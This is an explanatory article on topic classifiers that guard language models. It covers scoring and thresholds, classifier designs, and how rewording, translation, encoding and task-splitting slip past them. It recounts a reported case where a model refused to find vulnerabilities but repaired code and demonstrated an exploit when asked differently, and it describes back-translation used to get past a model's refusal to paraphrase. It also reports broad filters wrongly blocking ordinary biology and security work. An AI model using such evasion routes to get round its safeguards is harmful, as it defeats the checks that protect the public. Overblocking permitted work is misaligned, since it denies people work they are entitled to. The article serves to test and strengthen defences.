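# How rewording, translation, encoding and task-splitting get past topic classifiers, and how to test and strengthen them

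## What topic classifiers are and how they reach a verdict

A topic classifier is a program that decides whether a text belongs to a given subject, such as biology or tax advice. Developers pair one with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to enforce a domain restriction, a rule that keeps the system within a subject area or out of one. The model that answers the user is called the guarded model because the classifier protects it. When the classifier flags a message, the system can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model or hold it for closer review.

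A missed request does the most harm in hazardous subjects such as biology. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries and re-routed them to Opus 5, a model less able in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company started with a very broad one. That filter also re-routed ordinary health and classroom questions. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut these re-routings by about 85% in the company's tests.

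Most uses are more mundane. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, give the example of a healthcare-policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. This harms nobody, but a chatbot that goes off topic so easily may also give medical or legal advice its owner never meant to offer. Platforms that host other people's posts also need topic filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions finding posts about cheating on a video-game forum.

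Suppose a bank runs an assistant that may discuss accounts, cards and loans but must not give tax advice. If a customer asks, "Can I deduct my home office from my income tax?", the filter should block the question. If another asks, "Where do I download my annual tax statement?", the filter should let it through because the question is about the bank's own paperwork.

### From a score to a verdict

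Most classifiers first compute a score, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly a text seems to belong to the subject. The system blocks or escalates any text that scores above a set threshold. Suppose the deduction question scores 0.91 and the statement question 0.62. With the same classifier, the bank blocks only the deduction question at a threshold of 0.7, both questions at 0.6, and neither at 0.95.

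Two rates describe how well a filter does at a given threshold:

Recall = forbidden items caught / all forbidden items

False-positive rate = permitted items wrongly flagged / all permitted items

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 ask for tax advice. The filter flags 90 of those, a recall of 90%, and 18 of the other 900, a false-positive rate of 2%. Both rates can rise when the threshold is lowered and fall when it is raised, so neither means much without the other. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models, which are language models that judge whether another model's inputs, outputs or actions are allowed. The LlamaGuard models handled 97–99% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones, so a buyer who tested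 them only on everyday traffic would have overrated them.

Some studies report precision, the share of flagged items that really are forbidden, instead of the false-positive rate. For the bank, precision is 90 out of 108, or 83%. It would drop sharply if tax questions were rarer, so the base rate matters when choosing a threshold.

### Five designs

The simplest filter is a word list. The bank lists "tax", "deduct" and "taxable", and the program blocks any message that contains one of them. The list stops the harmless question about the statement but misses the customer who asks how to keep more of his salary from the state. Chua and colleagues count frequent false positives and poor adaptability among the faults of such lists, and add that nobody can write out every off-topic prompt by hand.

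**Embedding similarity** replaces words with geometry. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The builder embeds a description of the subject once, embeds each incoming message, and measures the angle between the two lists u and v with the cosine formula:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom line divides out their lengths. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The classifier blocks a message if the cosine between it and the description of the forbidden subject exceeds a threshold τ. For an assistant that must stay on its own subject, the classifier instead blocks a message if the cosine between it and the description of the assistant's job falls below τ.

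Chua and colleagues tested this second rule on 17,201 machine-written pairs of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a user message. When the filter flagged a message as off-topic, it was right 97% of the time. But its recall was 0.42, so it missed more than half of the off-topic messages, partly because of the threshold, which the team set by rule of thumb. A random off-topic pair scored as further off-topic than a random on-topic pair about 89% of the time, and a stricter threshold would have caught more off-topic messages but raised more false alarms.

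A **fine-tuned classifier** is a pre-trained language model trained further on labelled texts until it outputs a probability for the label. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than two million labelled pairs of system prompts and messages, worked mainly with a subset of roughly 17,000, and trained two versions of the classifier. The first turns the system prompt and the message into separate embeddings and trains extra layers to compare them. The second joins the two texts and processes them as one, so that it can weigh each word of the message against the instructions. Recall rose to 0.95 for the first and 0.99 for the second, with precision at 0.99 for both.

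These figures are somewhat inflated because the test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, though performance held up on pairs written by other language models. On three outside collections of harmful prompts, which should all count as off-topic for a specialised assistant, the version that joins the texts caught only 74–83%, and the other caught 86–99%.

In ordinary classifier training, OpenAI writes, "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy." It infers the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. Anthropic starts from written rules for its biology filter, but it turns them into training data and retrains the classifier on that data. If every example of tax advice in the bank's training set happens to contain the word "deduct", nothing in the training shows the classifier that the word is incidental.

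**Guard models that follow a written policy** are meant to remove that guesswork. Many older guard models sort texts into a fixed list of harms and tend to miss any harm that isn't on the list. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on rules from eight domains. In finance, where the rules cover subjects such as insider trading and money laundering, recall ranged from zero to 86%. A policy-following guard takes the policy and the text as inputs and returns a verdict, sometimes with its reasoning. The bank could write that telling a customer where to find a tax statement is allowed but telling her what she may deduct is not, and could change the rule by editing the sentence. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform on which each request can include its own list of forbidden categories and its own sensitivity threshold.

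The drawback is that the guard now has to reason. It must read a possibly long policy document, find the clauses that apply and base its verdict on them (*LPG*, 2026). Current models do this unevenly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, its open policy-following guard, reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on a test that counts an answer as correct only if the guard judges a text correctly under every policy supplied. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke, out of about twenty per policy. The best model, GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone and in 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules.

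Both tests are all-or-nothing, so a bank with one short rule can expect better results. But it should still expect exceptions, because the statement question is already one. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform its policy reader, which is slower and more expensive to run.

The fifth design does not read text at all. A **probe** is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe, the plainest kind, is a single formula:

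p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the activations at token t, w and b are values the builder fits on labelled exchanges, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies such probes while the answer is still streaming and averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single outlying score could get the whole exchange flagged.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states hold. Probes are attractive as filters because they need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that a probe reuses features the guarded model has already computed, whereas a separate language model would have to process the full text again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added classifiers of this kind for cyber misuse with GPT-5.6. The bank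 can use a probe only if it or its supplier has access to the model's internals.

### What the filter reads

A filter on the prompt can stop a request before the guarded model runs, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A filter on the answer, called an output classifier, checks the text the user would receive, but it may lack context. If the bank's customer follows up with "And for a flat I let out?", neither that message nor the reply "Yes, up to the same limit" mentions tax. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it.

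A filter can read text that it isn't asked to judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) notes that many systems show the guard model both the prompt and the answer but instruct it to judge only the answer. The checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the block can come before the answer or partway through it.

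### The classifier and the model's own refusals

Developers usually also train the guarded model itself to decline certain requests, and it may do so without a classifier. The classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can update it without retraining the model. Anthropic lists classifiers separately from safety training, access controls and offline monitoring in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

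Published attack rates often measure only one of these layers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests run on the model directly, without the classifiers used in production. The score therefore measures only the model's own refusals, and the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed against the product.

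*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the bank's situation. It tested 20 open-weight models without a classifier, using system prompts that confined each model to a job such as scheduling medical appointments. On average, the models failed to turn away 12.24% of plain off-topic questions, and 70.72% once another model had disguised the questions as in-scope requests. The results are good evidence of what happens when a business relies on instructions alone, but they don't show how a separate filter would have done.

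Young's study, by contrast, tests guard models with no guarded model behind them. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on public test prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. A miss in this study does not necessarily mean a harmful answer, since a guarded model might still have refused. Some evaluations score all the safeguards together. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a biology test on which the best performers refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts through model-level and system-level safeguards combined. A buyer cannot tell from a combined score how good the classifier is. Anyone using such figures needs to know whether a classifier was switched on and whether its blocks counted towards the score.

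### Four changes and one cause

The customer who wants to deduct her home office can reword the question, asking whether the spare room she works in could reduce what she owes the state each spring. She can translate it into Yoruba. She can encode it, for instance in a simple letter cipher that the assistant can decode. Or she can split up the task (decomposition), asking in separate messages what share of a flat one room makes up, what that share of her rent comes to and what "used only for work" usually means, and then fill in the form herself.

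All four exploit the same weakness. The bank wants to filter content, but its filter detects signs that usually accompany that content: certain words, a region of the embedding space, and patterns common to the labelled examples. These signs can change while the content stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos report that a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but scored another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. The word "unsafe" is the most likely cause of the lower score.

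Reading a written policy does not completely stop a classifier from relying on familiar wording. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their linked rules in invented terminology but kept the structure, GPT-5.5's score dropped from 35.3% to 12.9%. Some of that drop must come from having to learn new definitions, but it also suggests that the model had been relying partly on familiar vocabulary.

A change of this sort helps an attacker only if the guarded model can still recover the meaning. If neither the classifier nor the model can decode a cipher, the attacker gets no tax advice. The danger is that the model can often interpret many inputs that the classifier can't, because the classifier is usually the smaller and cheaper of the two and may have been trained on much narrower data. Chua and colleagues, for instance, worked mainly in English.

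Decomposition differs from the other techniques because the tax advice exists only in the combined answers. The question about the share of a flat really is arithmetic, so even a perfect single-message classifier would pass it. To catch the tax advice, the filter has to look at more than one message at a time.

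## Setting the boundary and the threshold

Calculating recall or a false-positive rate requires first sorting the test messages into forbidden and permitted. That takes a written rule more detailed than "no tax advice". For example, two sensible employees could disagree about whether the bank's assistant gives tax advice when it explains that interest on one of the bank's own savings accounts is tax-free.

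Suppose they each label the same 200 test messages. The first employee counts only questions about a customer's own tax bill as forbidden and finds 40, of which the filter flagged 38. The second also counts 20 questions about tax-free accounts, of which the filter flagged 4. The first reports a recall of 95% (38 of 40) and a false-positive rate of 2.5% (4 of 160). The second reports a recall of 70% (42 of 60) and no false positives. Neither made a mistake, and the filter's recall has no single correct value until the bank decides which reading it means.

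The rule should settle such close cases in advance, ideally with examples of what is allowed and what isn't. For instance, the assistant may tell a customer how much interest she earned last year, but not whether she has to declare it. If two people still label a message differently after reading the rule, it needs another sentence to settle that case.

### Test data before there is any traffic

Before launch, the bank has no customer messages to label. Chua and colleagues designed their off-topic filter for this situation. They first defined an off-topic message as one "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". They then listed awkward cases, such as very short or vague messages, messages in several languages and deliberate attempts to get around the scope. After that, they had a language model write the labelled pairs. They varied the domain, style and length, and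 added random seed words, to stop the model from repeating the same few messages.

A test built this way measures how the filter handles a language model's imitations of customer queries. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) provide a useful check in *Fence* because they trained a filter on partly synthetic data but tested it on real queries. The three work at JPMorgan Chase and built the filter to catch off-topic queries to a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They started with 250 harmless queries from real customers, and one language model wrote off-topic queries in a similar style. A second model classified queries as real or invented, and the team fed its explanations back into the first model's instructions. They then trained a small model on 250 real and 250 invented queries.

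The test set held 200 real queries, 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. The filter labelled 76% of them correctly, slightly less than the 77% that a filter letting everything through would have scored. The team's other measure, macro F1, is more informative because it combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the two classes. The filter scored 0.66, against about 0.44 for letting everything through and 0.45 for GPT-5.2 working from written instructions. The training therefore helped, but the result is far below the 0.99 that Chua and colleagues reported on machine-written pairs. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and amount of training data, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to synthetic testing.

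The training data may also be flawed. Every off-topic example was machine-written and every on-topic example was real, so a classifier could do well in training just by learning to recognise machine writing. Lakara and colleagues ran into a related problem when they let the second model's instructions evolve too. The model drifted from separating real from invented queries to separating safe from harmful ones, and they had to freeze its instructions. A bank that mixes real and invented messages would be better with some of each among both its on-topic and its off-topic examples.

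*Backprompting* (2025) focuses on the same step, generating production-like text for a filter against health advice. Even good synthetic data is only a starting point, so Chua and colleagues recommend sampling and labelling real messages once the system is live, then retraining. They also point out that the method requires a reasonably narrow assistant, because few messages are off-topic when the system prompt is "Chat about anything".

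### A whole subject or the harmful uses within it

The bank's rule covers a subject whatever the customer's motives, so an honest taxpayer and a tax cheat get the same refusal, and neither gains anything by disguising a question's purpose. In hazardous fields, developers often prefer to allow most of the subject and block only its harmful uses. This is much harder in a dual-use subject, where the same work can help or harm.

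Legitimate and dangerous work often overlap in biology. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. A classifier that reads only the request cannot distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker who sends the same request.

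Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow selection of queries related to bioweapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, gives two reasons for abandoning that boundary. The company was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore made the launch filter very broad, covering most chemistry requests as well as biology.

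A small, unsigned test on the site seconds0 gives a rough idea of how often a topic classifier blocks harmless questions. The tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 at launch, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to rank the subjects, but the pattern fits a filter that detects biology rather than danger. The tester counted the 43 blocks as false positives, though many were correct under the instruction to divert most biology questions.

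For the August retraining, Anthropic rewrote the rules to include detailed exceptions for benign uses and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the company continued to block largely by subject, using narrower subjects than before.

### The boundary for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers

Cybersecurity has a similar problem, where defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into software. An attacker can then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic sorted the field into four categories because it didn't want to block all of it.

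| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses); writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
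| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities; installing patches | Allow; blocks are likely to be false positives |

The prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, though Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them. Whether high-risk work is acceptable depends on who is asking and who authorised it. A classifier can't verify either from the text, since anyone can claim to own the server. Anthropic therefore blocks the high-risk category on Fable 5 and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

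The boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding is harder to test. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models would struggle to find it, and as low-risk otherwise. The wording of a request doesn't show which it is, so to label a test case, someone would have to run the other models on the same code. The label could also change as soon as a competitor released a better model.

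Anthropic also lists what these classifiers are not meant to catch, including game cheating, web scraping and scams without malware. A tester who counted such requests as misses would underestimate the classifiers' recall.

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the table the "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For a classifier that outputs a score, widening the margin means lowering the threshold.

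A wider margin catches more harmful requests and also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a reworded request that barely gets past the classifier may reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks.

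A wide margin also catches legitimate requests, and Fable 5's was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work frequently triggered the switch to the weaker model. One was "CVE", the label for entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. At launch, Anthropic had reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The same practitioner thought the company had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but its figure includes correct blocks. It also averages over the many users who never ask about security or biology, so the rate for a security engineer could be far higher.

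### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday night nobody could use it.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the report, gives the fullest description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers asked Fable 5 to look for security problems in open-source code with known vulnerabilities and in new code where they had planted some. The model refused, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

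Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next day. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies did so that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. A letter followed at about 5:30 p.m. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls covering every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

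This was arguably a bypass, because Fable 5 had declined a request and the researchers got much the same work out of it by asking differently. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to repair them, so an attacker could potentially use the same process to locate them. The demonstration of an exploit strengthens the case for calling it a bypass.

Administration officials went further, saying in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model and that Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, later defended the order before Congress.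 S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call.

Moussouris argues that there was no bypass, and that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need to find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day. She predicted that any attempt to block such prompts would only make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called for an end to the controls and argued that other models could do similar work. Anthropic's tests support the latter claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

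Most of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer and ran the comparison itself, and much of the government's case came from unnamed officials. But the claim that the technique unlocked the model's full cyber abilities looks weak. Neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports it, and Kahn also concludes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the model's most powerful capabilities.

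But it also seems too strong to say that nothing was bypassed. Anthropic calls the technique a "reported bypass" and places it in the safety margin. Under the four categories, that placement fits most of what the researchers did, because repairing known flaws is benign and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because writing exploits is on the high-risk list, which Anthropic intends to block. Failing to block the demonstration was therefore a miss, though it probably did little damage, because weaker models could write the same code.

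Anthropic published its detailed list of categories only after the model had returned, so during the dispute nobody could check the Amazon report against a public list of that kind. The government's criteria were no clearer. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions but asks for "clear rules and consistent standards".

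Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks and trained a new classifier against the reported technique, which it blocks in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

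The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, two activities from the bottom row of the table. Moussouris was therefore wrong that the behaviour could not be blocked, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. The 99% applies to one reported technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different wording of the same request.

Anthropic soon moved the boundary itself. With its next model, Opus 5, it let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocked searches of compiled programs. This boundary is much easier to test, because a classifier can detect whether the input is source code but not whether a rival model would have found the flaw. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for Fable 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber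 safeguards. The company attributes part of the drop to the new permission, so the figure doesn't measure how much the classifier has improved. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it actually chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable.

### Choosing a threshold when forbidden requests are rare

Once the boundary is fixed, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept. This depends heavily on how rare the forbidden requests are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are forbidden, and that its classifier has a recall of 95%. It catches 95 of the forbidden exchanges and misses 5. If the false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 permitted exchanges:

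Precision = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms:

Precision = 95 / (95 + 500) ≈ 16%

Even then, about five flags in six are wrong. Improving recall barely helps. A classifier that caught all 100 forbidden exchanges but had a 0.5% false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 2%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

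Whether this many false flags is acceptable depends on what the service does with a flagged exchange. Sending 5,000 harmless exchanges in a million to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but closing 5,000 customers' accounts would be indefensible. A service can also send flagged exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier before it acts on them.

Published precision figures can hide the problem, because many test sets contain a much higher proportion of forbidden items than real traffic does. The classifier with the 0.5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.5% on a test set that was half forbidden. Chua and colleagues balanced their pairs this way, and their best filter scored 0.99 for both precision and recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1%. If only one message in a hundred were off-topic, the same filter would have a precision of about 50%.

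The same caution applies to the threshold. If a classifier's score were the true probability p that a message is forbidden, the bank could work out the threshold from the costs of its mistakes. It should block a message when the expected cost of letting it through exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If the bank considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should block whenever p is above 0.1.

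Chua and colleagues found that their scores matched the observed share of off-topic messages, but they checked this on balanced data. On such data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is off-topic. If only 1% of the bank's real messages are off-topic, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the odds for a message with that score fall to 9 to 99. That is a probability of about 8%, so the bank should let the message through. Organisations often adjust the threshold in pilot tests with real users, and Chua and colleagues report typical values between 0.4 and 0.6.

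A pilot has to be large to confirm a very low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.05%, a thousand permitted messages produce 0.5 false alarms on average, so seeing none proves little. The bank would need tens of thousands of permitted messages for a reasonable estimate. These are easy to collect because most of its ordinary traffic is permitted, though someone still has to check that the flagged ones were harmless.

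## Testing whether rewording changes the verdict

Suppose the bank uses an embedding filter that blocks any message whose similarity to a description of tax advice exceeds 0.80. "Can I deduct my home office from my income tax?" scores 0.86, so the filter blocks it. "Could the spare room I work in lower what I owe the state each spring?" asks for the same advice but scores 0.74 and gets through.

The paraphrase lowered the score by 0.12, and the original was only 0.06 above the threshold. The filter would still have blocked a question that started at 0.95, even after the same drop. So whether a paraphrase changes the verdict depends on both how far the score moves and how close it was to the threshold. A threshold of 0.70 would catch both versions, but if the harmless question about downloading a tax statement scores 0.77, the filter would block that too, and no threshold would sort all three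 messages correctly.

### Why the score moves

An embedding model learns from its training data which texts count as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together won't necessarily place a question close to its correct answer, because the two use different words. An embedding model may likewise place a customer's roundabout question far from a formal description of tax advice.

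Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, measured the effect of rewording on messages much like the bank's. They had a language model paraphrase Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries sorted by intent, and tested five embedding models on the original and paraphrased queries. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on average, the largest drop among the seven kinds of English task they tried. They suspect that sorting by intent relies on particular keywords, which paraphrasing removes.

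Short texts seem more vulnerable to rewording because each word matters more. Scores did not fall at all on one collection whose texts averaged 461 words. A bigger embedding model may not help. Frank and Afli compared three sizes of the same model on a sentence-similarity task, and the smallest model's score fell the least.

A guard model processes each word in context, so it can often recognise tax advice without the word "tax". But standard training uses each labelled text separately and doesn't require the model to give two wordings of the same thing the same score. This may explain the uneven scores that Pinneri and Louizos found for refusals, where a good average can hide an extreme failure. With Llama Guard 3 8B, one refusal averaged a safety score of 0.98 across many prompts, but after one of those prompts its score differed by 0.96 from that of a longer refusal.

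Older hate-speech filters had the same weakness. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a suite of test cases for such filters, and found that negation and small rewordings often made them misclassify text. In 2020, Jin and colleagues changed the verdicts of other text classifiers with small edits that kept the meaning.

### How to run the test

The test starts with both forbidden and permitted messages that the bank has already labelled under its written rule. Public test sets are a poor source because the filter may have been trained on them. This may partly explain why Qwen3Guard-8B did so badly on Young's new prompts, although those prompts may also have been harder. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

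A language model can write the paraphrases, ideally several per message in different styles, and people should add some of their own. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows why one wording is too few. The researchers sent 370 harmful requests to five chat models in five forms each, including a paraphrase, a translation and an indirect question. On average, a single form exposed about 53% of the requests that a model answered harmfully in at least one form, and three forms exposed about 85%. These models had no separate filter, but testing a classifier with one wording can miss failures in the same way.

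The language model may refuse to reword requests on hazardous subjects. Zhou and colleagues got around this by machine-translating the requests into another language and back. The paraphrases also need to differ enough from the original, or the filter will look better than it is. Frank and Afli chose their paraphrasing model partly because it changed more words than the alternatives, and in a first comparison, larger changes came with larger drops in accuracy.

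**Checking the meaning** is the hardest step. Embedding similarity is not enough on its own. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about grant funding reversed its meaning but left the similarity at 0.98. Language models also make many mistakes. When Pinneri and Louizos used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to judge sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it called equivalent were. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but it then recognised fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. *SPARTA* (2025) added a similarity filter to a language-model check because of such mistakes, but precision at the chosen cut-off was still only 0.67.

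The bank should therefore have someone read at least every pair whose verdict flipped, since those pairs determine the result. That person has to decide whether both versions should get the same label under the bank's rule. "Where can I read about deducting a home office?" is close to the original question, but it is a request for a source instead of advice, and the rule may allow that.

For each set of paraphrases, the bank can then calculate the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest, and check whether any verdict flipped. The flip rate can be counted per paraphrase or per question. Suppose the filter catches 100 forbidden questions and the bank writes five paraphrases of each. If 40 of the 500 paraphrases get through, and they belong to 30 different questions, the flip rate is 8% per paraphrase but 30% per question. The per-paraphrase rate applies to a customer who happens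 to phrase the question differently, while the per-question rate is closer to what a persistent customer can achieve. Flips among permitted messages need a separate count because they are new false alarms.

**Subtracting the noise** comes last. Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to wording. A guard model can give different answers to the same text, and an extra space can change how the model divides the text into tokens. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this with a placebo, a copy of each request that differed only in its spaces. They then calculated:

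Adjusted flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate after the placebo

Comparing against the placebo can make a large difference. A general model prompted to act as a guard, gpt-oss-120b, changed 14.9% of its verdicts when a person reworded the request. But it also changed 12.7% after the placebo, so the rewording accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

The placebo should get as many attempts as the rewording, so if the bank counts a question as flipped when any of five paraphrases gets through, it should also try the placebo five times. Zhou and colleagues did this for two of their models by sending each original request five times, and no request that had been safe the first time became unsafe. Placebo flips are still errors, though, and a filter that changes its verdict because of a space needs repair regardless of the adjusted rate.

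A test gains more from new questions than from extra paraphrases, because versions of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow because their 1,220 test cases come from only 58 requests.

### Flip rates in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos ran this kind of test, without a placebo, in *Guarding the Meaning*. They had Qwen 1.5 4B answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech collection, and paraphrase its own answers. Six open guard models gave each answer a safety score, with 0.5 as the cut-off. The researchers classed each answer as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), confidently safe (0.75 or more) or ambiguous (in between), based on the score of its original wording. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

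| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Average of the three groups | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% | 51% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.1% | 28% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.8% | 28% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% | 30% | 16% |
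| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% | 35% | 7% |

Flips among ambiguous answers are unsurprising because a small shift is enough to change the verdict. The first column is worrying because the guards had confidently flagged these answers, yet for between a third and three quarters of them, at least one paraphrase passed as safe.

The true rates are probably lower. Several figures in the first column are simple fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the group contained few answers. The weak meaning check must also have let some false paraphrases through. In one published example, "Prevent any unauthorized access" counts as a rewording of "Don't let anyone in", though the first allows authorised people to enter. Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, and that change may well have been correct.

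### Training on paraphrase sets

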